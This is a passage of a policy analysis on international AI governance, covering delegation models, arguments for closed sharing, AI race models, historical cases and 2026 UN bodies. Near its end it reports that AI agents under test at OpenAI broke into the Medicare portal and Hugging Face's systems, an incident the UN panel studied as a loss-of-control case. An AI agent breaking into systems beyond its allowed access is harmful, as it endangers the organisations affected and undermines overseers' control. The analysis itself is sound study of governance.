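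Two states each set a policy. Each has an ideal that suits its own circumstances, which the other knows only roughly, but each would also like the two policies to be similar. If d is a state's policy, θ its ideal, d′ the other state's policy and β the importance of similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the state's loss is (1 − β)(d − θ)² + β(d − d′)². Events then follow in three steps:

1. Each state learns its own ideal.
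2. Each tries to show the other how strongly it feels. Words are free, so it may also spend money, which counts as a further loss.
3. Without an organisation, each state sets its own policy. With one, the organisation sets both policies and gives the two states equal weight.

An earlier version of the paper, *International Coordination and the Informational Rationale for Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2022), gives a real example of the spending in step 2. France used subsidies, exhibitions and promotional tours to persuade other countries to adopt its standard for colour television. A state can pull another's policy closer to its own ideal by making its position look more extreme than it is. Other states know this and discount what it says, so it has to spend to convince them.

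An organisation brings the two states' policies closer together, which benefits both states. But it also makes them spend more, for two reasons. First, each state must now persuade the organisation even about its own policy, which it could otherwise have set alone. Second, the organisation cares more about keeping the policies similar, so it is more willing to move both towards a state that claims an extreme position. States therefore gain more from exaggerating, and must spend more to prove that they are not doing so. They learn each other's ideals in full with or without the organisation.

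A numerical example shows how the gain and the cost compare. Suppose two states are choosing how long a developer must wait between testing a model and releasing it. One state's ideal is expected to be around 30 days and the other's around 90, and each state cares as much about having similar waiting periods as about reaching its own ideal. The formulas in *Supplementary Information for "International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation"* give these results when the ideals are exactly 30 and 90 days.

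| | Each state decides | The organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| First state's waiting period | 50 days | 54 days |
| Second state's waiting period | 70 days | 66 days |
| Difference | 20 days | 12 days |
| Spending on persuasion | 1 | 1.8 times as much |

Before the states know their exact ideals, they gain from the organisation only if each ideal is certain to fall within about eight days of its expected value. If they cared about almost nothing except having similar policies, the limit would rise only to about 11 days. Beyond that limit, the extra spending outweighs the benefit of more similar policies.

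The states' aims must also be close enough. If states decide about the organisation after learning their own ideals, all of them want it when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is middling, only a state whose ideal lies towards the other's wants it, and states with more extreme ideals prefer to decide for themselves.

Rivals such as the United States and China disagree about much of AI policy and are unsure of each other's aims, and the model predicts that states will not delegate under these conditions. A leading AI power may also care little whether its rules match those of other countries. In an extension of the model, a state that places no value on having similar rules never prefers to delegate, while a partner that values similarity always prefers to. The partner would have to compensate the leading state, or give it more say in the organisation, to persuade it to delegate.

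The model probably overstates the cost of an organisation somewhat, because it is based on full exchange of information, which is the worst case for spending. In practice, states might settle for a rougher idea of each other's aims and spend less. They could also limit what the organisation may decide, so that there is less to gain from influencing it. For example, an AI body that could only choose a waiting period between 50 and 70 days would attract less lobbying than one that could choose any period.

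Most importantly, Awad and Riquelme's model applies only to organisations with some power to enforce their decisions, not to bodies that merely let states communicate. The incentives in a warning system would also be different, since a state that has had an AI incident is more likely to play it down than to exaggerate it. Rivals that would never let a common body set their AI policy could still have good reasons to exchange warnings through it.

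## Arguments for closed sharing

Even a state willing to exchange warnings has reasons to keep most of what it knows about AI within a small circle. More recipients mean more chances of a leak. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, and a report of a weakness can help an attacker find it. Officials may speak more frankly in a small group. Researchers have also used formal models to argue that news that a rival is close behind can push developers to cut corners on safety.

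### Leaks

The more governments receive a secret, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose that each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, and that one leak does not make another more likely. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for five governments, 18 per cent for ten and 98 per cent for all 193 members of the UN. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the chance rises with the number of recipients for any fixed figure. A holder that picks the recipients can also choose governments with good security, and it has fewer suspects to investigate if something leaks.

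The calculation treats every leak as equally harmful, but many secrets stop being useful to attackers. For example, a description of a weakness does little damage once everyone has fixed it. Governments could first tell the people who can fix the weakness, then tell everyone else a few weeks later, provided that somebody holds them to the date. The case for permanently restricting information to a small group is much stronger when the information stays dangerous, as with detailed tasks for testing whether a model can help make biological weapons.

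### Safety research that strengthens a rival

Many techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This technique came partly from safety research and helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A government that shares a similar technique could make a rival's AI safer but also strengthen the rival.

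*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal analysis of races between states, examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In its model, if the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the state behind uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing safety research that also helped it catch up could therefore lead it to use a risky system.

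A leading state can also share knowledge in exchange for another state's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. This would still be closed sharing, because the leading state would choose what to offer and to whom. But the model suggests that by sharing nothing, a leading state may give up a means of influence.

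### Weaknesses and candour

A public warning in August about the Medicare portal would have helped criminals until the agency repaired the portal. But keeping a weakness secret does not protect against attackers who already know of it, and it leaves other exposed governments unwarned. The risk of attack is therefore a good reason to delay publication until the repair, but a weaker reason to withhold the information from other governments.

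A rule can more easily make officials share documents than speak candidly. Officials who expect a newspaper or a rival to learn what they say tend to read out agreed statements. Among a few trusted colleagues, they can admit that a test failed or that they suspect one of their own companies of hiding something. A duty to share would not easily draw out such admissions, because nobody else knows there is anything to admit. Officials need to trust each other to speak this openly, and protected disclosure to an organisation's staff cannot create that trust, even if it keeps documents safe.

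Erdélyi and Goldsmith associate close control with homogeneous groups. Members of a small, homogeneous group may trust each other more easily, but they are also more likely to share the same blind spots.

### The race argument

One argument for closed sharing is that it can be safer for competitors not to know how close they are to each other. Developers who want to be first can save time by taking fewer precautions, and the more they think this will help them win, the more precautions they give up. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it may drop some precautions, and the rival may respond by dropping more. An accident could then harm everyone, including people in countries that took no part in the race.

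Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
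3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum μ is high, skill matters more, and teams are often too far apart for the one behind to catch up by giving up safety.

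In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. The researchers compared three conditions: teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose total safety. A team that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add one point of disaster risk to the half of races it would have won anyway. That is an average loss of half a point, which cancels the gain.

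If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team will probably win, so it protects its likely success by giving up less safety than a weak team does. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster if it wins.

If the leader and its rival both know everything, the gap between their capabilities determines the leader's safety level. Suppose their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0 (1.5 minus 0.5), and the rival could win with any level below 0.2. The rival would do so because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader therefore lowers its own level to 0.3, so that the rival can't overtake it even by giving up all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent.

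The table gives the general formulas and the results for this example. In the formulas, n is the number of teams and Δ is the gap between the best two. The last column averages over all the capabilities the two teams might have.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Winner's safety at 1.5 against 1.2 | Disaster in that race | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (ne) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
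| Their own capability | c / (ne − e + 1) | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

In this example, full knowledge makes races more dangerous on average. Teams that know only their own capability run a very dangerous race only if both are weak, while teams with full knowledge do so whenever their capabilities are close. Full knowledge can still make a particular race safer. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, a leader who knew only its own would choose a safety level of 0.95, but a leader who also knew how far behind its rival was would choose total safety.

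Secrecy between governments cannot create the safest condition, because a developer that hides its test results from others still knows them itself. The realistic choice is between teams knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, for which the figures here are 33 and 42 per cent respectively.

That difference also depends on the numbers chosen. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give a 56 per cent chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know everyone's, so openness is safer. With the original numbers but five teams instead of two, the chance is about 67 per cent either way. Several companies in the United States and China build advanced AI, so the real number of competitors may be closer to five than to two.

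Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to share more in races where enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep their knowledge secret where enmity is high or skill matters a lot. They also warned that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager therefore include luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time if m is 2, 86 per cent if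 m is 6 and 95 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states are more likely to gain by giving up safety. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44. When states knew each other's capability, rather than only their own, the race was more dangerous if decisiveness was above about 6 and safer if it was below.

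The switch occurs because states respond to luck differently in the two conditions. Two states that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny lead decides the race. They have much less reason if luck may decide it, so both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own low capability has to guess how far behind it is, and it keeps taking risks over a wider range. Openness also shows some states that they have almost no chance, so they stop competing.

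Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with past races:

- In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union to be far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.
- The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, gave its own programme a higher priority and launched a satellite within four months.
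- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.

The missile case supports openness, since reliable information would have shown the Americans that they were ahead. The other two support secrecy between close competitors. All three illustrate how the model could apply to real events, but they are weak tests of it. For instance, the number of missiles a country builds does not measure how many precautions it gave up.

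Emery-Xu and colleagues advise states to be open early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and more secretive near the end. This advice is difficult to follow because a government would have to know how decisive the race is. In the model, both states know this, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest extending it so that each can have its own view. Unfounded confidence in rapid progress could then lead states to take unnecessary risks.

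They also examined races in which the loser's precautions matter too, for instance because both states run dangerous tests along the way. These races were riskier, since each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. AI development so far has been closer to this version. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was taking part in an internal test, and the trouble it caused did not depend on OpenAI winning a race.

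### What the race models leave out

Both models deal only with information about how capable each competitor is, such as unpublished test results. The models give some support to Thurnherr's advice to withhold those results before release. Neither model covers incident reports, vulnerabilities, safety techniques or standards for testing.

Incident reports differ from news about capability because recipients can learn from them. The models leave out this learning. In them, a team becomes safer only by giving up some of its score, and everyone already knows exactly how much danger a given level of precaution leaves. From a real incident report, a team could learn how to avoid a rival's mistake with little loss of score, and that the technology is more dangerous than it thought. Both lessons would tend to make a race safer.

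A detailed account of an agent breaking into a well-defended network might also show how advanced its developer is, but a short warning that left out the details would not. The race argument therefore supports keeping some test results secret in a close race, but gives little reason to withhold a warning.

The models also leave out agreements between states. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that where states can make agreements, information can let each adjust its behaviour to the other's. Two states that have promised to slow down need to know about each other's progress, even if that knowledge would have been dangerous without the promise.

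### The United States, Britain and the bomb

Erdélyi and Goldsmith gave no example for their claim that states are cautious about sharing information on highly consequential technologies. The atomic bomb is an obvious test of it, and American policy towards Britain makes the test demanding because the two countries were close allies.

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. In 1944 President Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Two years later the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most of the exchange of atomic information with Britain and other countries. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised, because the two governments had kept their agreements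 secret.

American secrecy hurt Britain more than the United States. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb, and scientists had to reconstruct work that some of them had seen or done in America. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Secrecy also hurt the United States. The American programme needed uranium ore from the Belgian Congo to which Britain had a claim, and in January 1948 the United States offered a limited technical exchange partly to obtain it. Secrecy delayed the British bomb but did not prevent it, and the two allies paid for much of the same research twice.

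The fear of leaks was well founded. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project with the British mission, passed information on the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. His confession in January 1950 helped to end talks on restoring the exchange. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Excluding Britain would not have solved the problem, because some of the Americans on the project were also spies, and the most damaging secrets had already leaked by 1946.

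In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the United States and Britain signed a mutual defence agreement that restored the exchange. Sputnik had increased American fears of Soviet technology, and Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. Britain then obtained American warhead designs and a reactor for its first nuclear submarine. The United States gained access to British research and had an ally that no longer needed to repeat American work.

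The case supports part of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's claim. The United States guarded the technology, even from an ally it had made a promise to. But it had shared during the war and did so again in 1958, both times when it feared a common enemy. States' caution evidently depends on how much they need each other. What Britain could offer also mattered. A country with no leading AI developer has less to trade than Britain had in 1958, and might have to wait longer for access. These secrets concerned how to build weapons, so the case is a better guide to how states will treat methods for building advanced AI than to how they will treat incident reports.

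### The copying accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies responsible for intelligence, cyber security and federal policing accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, this does not require the strong model's code or internal parameters.

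NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from models including Claude and GPT since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some used networks of intermediaries to evade restrictions on customers' locations. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

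China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. China had made its own accusation in July, according to the AFP headline *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The two governments disagree about what these companies did and whether it was illegitimate, but neither disputes that developers distil models.

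If the American account is right, it supports the concern about strengthening rivals, because it shows that a rival can gain a lot from harmless-looking answers that the model would give to a customer. But the answers came from products on sale, so withholding incident reports or test results from other governments would not have prevented the copying.

The agencies combined open and closed sharing. They let anyone share their warning, which described the methods used, even though the accused companies could read it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation that the agencies told developers to look for, such as an account active around the clock. A company could avoid showing that sign by adding pauses. For the wider response, the agencies proposed sharing information among the US government, industry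 and "allied nations", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

Developers' proposed defences against copying could also affect countries that had copied nothing. Help Net Security reports that developers could alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, or secretly switch them to a weaker model. A foreign institute that ran thousands of automated tests through ordinary accounts might be mistaken for a copier and unknowingly test the wrong model. To rely on its results, it would need the developer to recognise it as a tester, which would make it more dependent on closed arrangements.

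### Government access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding security weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that there are about 200 of these organisations, including the technology company Cisco and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

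The British government had direct access to Claude Mythos Preview through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model before its release and published its main findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models at security puzzles and much better at simulated attacks with many steps. AISI later received a newer version to test. All other governments could read the published results, but this did not let them run their own tests.

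Techzine reports that the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, was invited to join Project Glasswing but learned in June that access was no longer possible. On 12 June the US government had restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, and that some participants kept access to it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. It is therefore unclear whether the order required Anthropic to refuse ENISA or the company was being cautious.

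Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. A source quoted in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) said more than 100 would receive it. Critics objected that nobody knew how the government had chosen them. It is unclear whether any government besides the British had tested Mythos Preview, or had received findings that AISI did not publish. American export controls on the newer models do not show whether American agencies had tested the preview.

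Restricting such a model helps keep it from criminals, who could use it to find weaknesses to attack. The restriction also kept it from ENISA, an agency that helps European countries defend their networks. ENISA's experience also shows that access can depend on both the company that has the model and the government that controls its export. European officials could learn from the British results that the danger was growing, but not which of their own systems were vulnerable.

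## Routine administration and crisis management as tasks of an international AI body

ENISA had no international body to turn to when its access to Mythos Preview fell through. Governments creating one would have to decide whether its staff should mainly do recurring work or respond to emergencies.

### An ordinary week and the first 48 hours

In an ordinary week, the staff of an international AI body might remind three governments that their incident reports are late, check whether two institutes ran a test the same way, circulate a new draft of a standard, and prepare the agenda for a spring meeting. Most of this routine administration could wait another week without harm.

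Crisis management would look very different. Suppose a government reports at midnight that an AI agent has broken into its hospitals' booking systems and may be doing the same abroad. The staff might work to a timetable like this one, in which the hours are only illustrative:

1. Within two hours, a duty officer calls the government back to confirm the report, then calls the agent's developer.
2. Within six hours, the staff send every member a short warning about which systems to check.
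3. Within 12 hours, specialists from several countries compare their logs to find out whether they are dealing with the same agent.
4. Within 24 hours, ministers decide on a joint call whether to demand that the developer shut the agent down.
5. Within 48 hours, the staff send a fuller account to the people who can repair the systems, and correct any mistakes in the first warning.

Nearly every step in responding to a crisis depends on something prepared in advance, such as a telephone number that is answered at night, a standard report form or an agreed definition of an incident. A crisis body would therefore spend most of its time on routine work, including exercises. A body that only writes standards, by contrast, can do its job without overnight staff.

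### Size, crisis and uncertainty

An international AI body could need a large or a small staff for either routine work or crises, although the theory of formal and informal organisations associates routine work with a large administration and crises with a small one. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of a week takes five people on 40-hour weeks, so a crisis service that only passed on alerts could be small, but one that sent its own investigators would have to be much larger. For routine work, a body that inspected AI developers might need hundreds of employees, while one that published a yearly list of definitions could leave nearly everything to its members' own officials.

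Crisis and uncertainty, which the theory groups together, also call for different responses. Uncertainty management is cooperation among states that do not yet know what the problem is or what the others want. For example, governments may be unsure whether a test for deception in AI models measures anything real, but they face no emergency and can spend two years comparing results. A crisis can also occur without uncertainty, as when a payment system fails for a reason its engineers fully understand and banks in six countries need to act by morning.

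Responding to a crisis requires speed and someone with the authority to decide, while dealing with uncertainty requires time, rules that are easy to revise, and enough participants to bring in different evidence. A forum in which 170 governments explore their disagreements would be poorly suited to making urgent decisions. Two governments could settle an urgent question quickly over a hotline between their capitals, but they would learn little from it about how AI affects the rest of the world.

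### Starting informally and formalising later

The advice that Erdélyi and Goldsmith gave in 2020, to start informally and perhaps formalise later, rests on five premises:

1. AI is new and develops in ways that states cannot foresee.
2. States disagree about it too widely to accept binding rules soon.
3. Waiting is costly, because unregulated AI may cause harm and governments will meanwhile adopt conflicting national policies that are politically hard to undo.
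4. An informal body can start quickly, and working in it gives states time to learn about AI and find common ground.
5. If agreement grows, states may want binding rules, which need a larger staff to oversee them and settle disputes.

States should begin with an informal body, closed information sharing and soft law, such as recommendations, guidelines and standards. As they come to agree, they should add administration, binding rules and more open sharing. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a neutral country to host the body, and they left open whether it would ever reach the later stages.

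This order runs from managing uncertainty towards routine administration, so a move in the opposite direction, from administration to crisis work, needs a different argument.

The third premise no longer fully holds. An informal body in 2020 might have engaged governments before their policies diverged. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the United States, the European Union and China were pursuing openly competing visions of AI governance. A new body would have to reconcile policies that governments have already defended at home.

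Uncertainty is also a weaker argument for informality than it seems. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites research that associates uncertainty about technology and about states' preferences with somewhat more centralised arrangements. A central body could employ people to follow the technology and warn members of coming changes. It could still be informal, but it would need more support than the minimal administration Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend starting with.

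The fifth premise depends on how international bodies develop after their early years, and trade and finance offer two long records.

### The GATT

Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, as an informal arrangement that gradually became formal. The WTO has had the kind of authority they expect an AI body to need eventually. According to Cihon and colleagues, WTO rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Trade rules did not have this effect before the WTO existed.

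But the GATT's members made binding tariff commitments from the start rather than beginning with soft law, though they had no formal organisation. Tariffs were also a familiar subject in 1947, and negotiating cuts in successive rounds was closer to routine administration than to managing uncertainty. The GATT therefore shows that administration can develop around rules that states already accept. It is weaker evidence that states which cannot yet agree on rules will do so by meeting informally. The GATT's pace is also discouraging. It took 47 years to become a formal organisation, and an AI body that started in 2027 and took as long would become one in 2074.

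### The G20

The G20 began as a group of finance ministers in the 1990s. Heads of government first met as the G20 in 2008 to coordinate their response to the global financial crisis. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling, 2021) traces what happened to the group over the following decade, partly by sorting the commitments in its summit declarations by topic. It classifies four topics as directly related to the crisis: financial regulation, reform of the international financial institutions, macroeconomic policy and trade.

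| | Early years of the leaders' G20 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commitments on the four crisis topics | 88% (2008) | 23% |
| Working groups and task forces | 4 | 18 |
| Face-to-face meetings in a year | About a dozen | 114 |
| International organisations taking part in the summit process | 4 | 8 |

Leaders used the G20 for subjects as varied as climate change and digital trade, often because formal organisations had failed to agree on them. Over the decade, a subject stayed on the agenda for seven summits on average. The group had become a standing forum with a large administration but still had no secretariat.

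Members supply that administration themselves. The country in the chair hosts the meetings, drafts documents and runs an online platform for sharing them. It also works with the previous and next chairs so that work continues from one chair to the next. Each leader has a personal representative, called a Sherpa, who negotiates most of the final declaration before the summit. These contacts can continue during serious disputes. After the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, some governments considered excluding Russia from the next summit. The Russian Sherpa later recalled that the Sherpas kept working together with little interruption, and Australian and Turkish officials confirmed this.

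From 2008 onwards, the G20 moved from crisis management towards routine work, again the reverse of a move from administration to crises. The years before 2008 complicate this, because when the crash came, the leaders took over a forum that finance ministers had been using for years, including its system of cooperation between successive chairs. So the G20 gives some support to the idea that routine contacts prepare governments for an emergency, but none to the idea that a standing body should give up routine work for crises.

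### When an informal body stays informal

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's plan would not lead to binding rules if its first stage became permanent. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal bodies rarely become formal ones, and the G20 illustrates why. In 2010 South Korea reportedly called for a "cyber" secretariat, and France then proposed a permanent one. Brazil, Canada and China were sympathetic, but Japan, Italy and the United States were opposed. In 2011 the British prime minister, David Cameron, suggested a compromise in which members would lend a small staff, controlled by the chair. Leaders acknowledged his report and declared that the G20 should remain informal. In 2014 Australia tried, with little success, to shrink the agenda to fit the organisation.

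Agreement that the G20 was useful had grown, but this did not lead its members to formalise it. Some members valued it because it had no independent staff, and a few of them were enough to block a change. In an AI body, the United States and China would have similar reasons to object and at least as much power to do so.

An international body can stay informal and still succeed. Erdélyi and Goldsmith themselves point to bodies whose success seems to depend on informality, such as the Basel Committee. They also describe lasting partnerships between informal and formal bodies. The Australia Group, an informal group on chemical and biological weapons, works alongside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a treaty and a staff, without either having to turn into the other.

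Hagebölling distinguishes centralisation, an organised structure with administrative support, from independence, the capacity to act apart from the members. The G20, an informal body, has plenty of centralisation but very little independence. Informal bodies can therefore keep negotiations going and circulate information, but they struggle to raise problems that members would rather ignore or to check whether members keep their promises. In finance, the major economies partly make up for this because the Financial Stability Board, which has little autonomy, relies heavily on monitoring by the International Monetary Fund.

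AI has no equivalent of the Fund to supply independent facts. If a powerful member reported that an incident was over, the staff of an informal body would have to rely on that member's account. Keeping the body informal permanently would therefore harm incident investigation and compliance checks the most, and exchanges about testing methods much less.

Placing the informal group inside a formal organisation from the start can reduce the risk. Erdélyi and Goldsmith considered the OECD's AI observatory and UNESCO's work on AI as candidates partly because each offered a loose forum within an established organisation. The founders could also set a date on which the arrangement lapses unless members renew or revise it. Opponents of a secretariat could still refuse to create one, but they would have to win the argument again instead of letting the existing arrangement continue.

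### What a central body might do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed list of tasks, grouping eight functions into four possible institutions.

| Possible institution | Functions | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards; help states apply them; monitor compliance; control inputs such as computing power | International Civil Aviation Organization |
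| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI; give more countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct or support safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

The eight functions are mostly recurring tasks. Monitoring, for instance, could range from states' reports on their own compliance to inspections of large data centres. The list includes neither incident reporting nor emergency response. Ho and colleagues come closest when they suggest that smaller groups of leading AI states may have to deal with urgent risks at first, because setting standards among many countries is slow. They also suggest that the Collaborative could use its own AI systems to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They call their list non-exhaustive, so the omission does not mean they rejected crisis work.

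In December 2023, an interim report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised the secretary-general, listed both reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses among the functions that global AI governance should perform. Experts who agreed on the value of common standards and scientific assessment differed on whether to include emergency response.

### For and against centralisation

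Several institutions could share these tasks, or states could give most of them to one. Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the second arrangement, in which a single global institution governs a set of AI issues. Centralisation saves money because members pay for one secretariat and one set of scarce machine learning specialists. Poorer countries gain most, since they cannot send delegates to a dozen forums. A central body can also prevent contradictory rules. Under the treaty to protect the ozone layer, states encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch worked against climate policy. A later amendment resolved the conflict.

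However, central bodies tend to be slow to set up. States took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. Cihon and colleagues also compare two GATT negotiations. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The Uruguay Round began in 1986, and its 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The comparison overstates the effect of the number of parties, because the later round also covered subjects such as services and intellectual property. Still, AI has two features that tend to prolong negotiations: a few states hold most of the technology, and companies know far more than governments. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told a Geneva audience in July 2026 that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported.

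Once it exists, a central body may also be brittle, breaking or becoming useless when conditions change. Lobbyists have only one institution to capture. Old procedures can outlive their purpose, as they did at the International Labour Organization, which struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. If the body fails, everything it was responsible for fails with it, and governments may be reluctant to try again. An ineffective body that survives can be just as harmful, because it stands in the way of a better one.

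Members also have to balance broad membership against strict rules. Strict rules drive some states away, possibly those with the most advanced AI. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. An AI body that did the same might include the states it needs but have very few obligations to enforce.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on how a central body is designed, and that locking in a bad structure could be worse than having many separate bodies. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies begin to coordinate on their own.

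Most of their warnings concern bodies that make rules. An office that only receives incident reports and passes on warnings raises fewer difficulties, because states would not have to agree first on how to regulate AI. It would take time to set up, but afterwards a government in trouble could make one call instead of guessing which of ten forums to contact. Brittleness remains a serious danger, since one overloaded office could delay every warning. Members could reduce that danger by keeping direct contacts with each other as a backup.

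### The UN's panel and Dialogue in 2026

In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are closer to uncertainty management than to routine administration or crisis management.

The panel has 40 independent experts from all regions. To inform the Dialogue, it writes annual reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs on new issues. Its remit excludes military AI, and its reports must not prescribe policy. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and planned a fuller one for 2027, according to *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express. The panel found that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic". It also described a dilemma for governments, which may suffer serious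 harm if they wait for scientific certainty before acting.

The panel's first brief examined a real emergency after it had ended, as an accident investigator would. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September. The experts treated the breach as evidence about how humans could lose control of AI agents, and separated what the incident showed from what might happen in future. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. The panel's secretariat provides logistical, administrative and other support, but the UN does not mention any role in receiving alerts or coordinating a response.

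The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 from 163 countries. By either count, the Dialogue included far more governments than the network of AI safety institutes.

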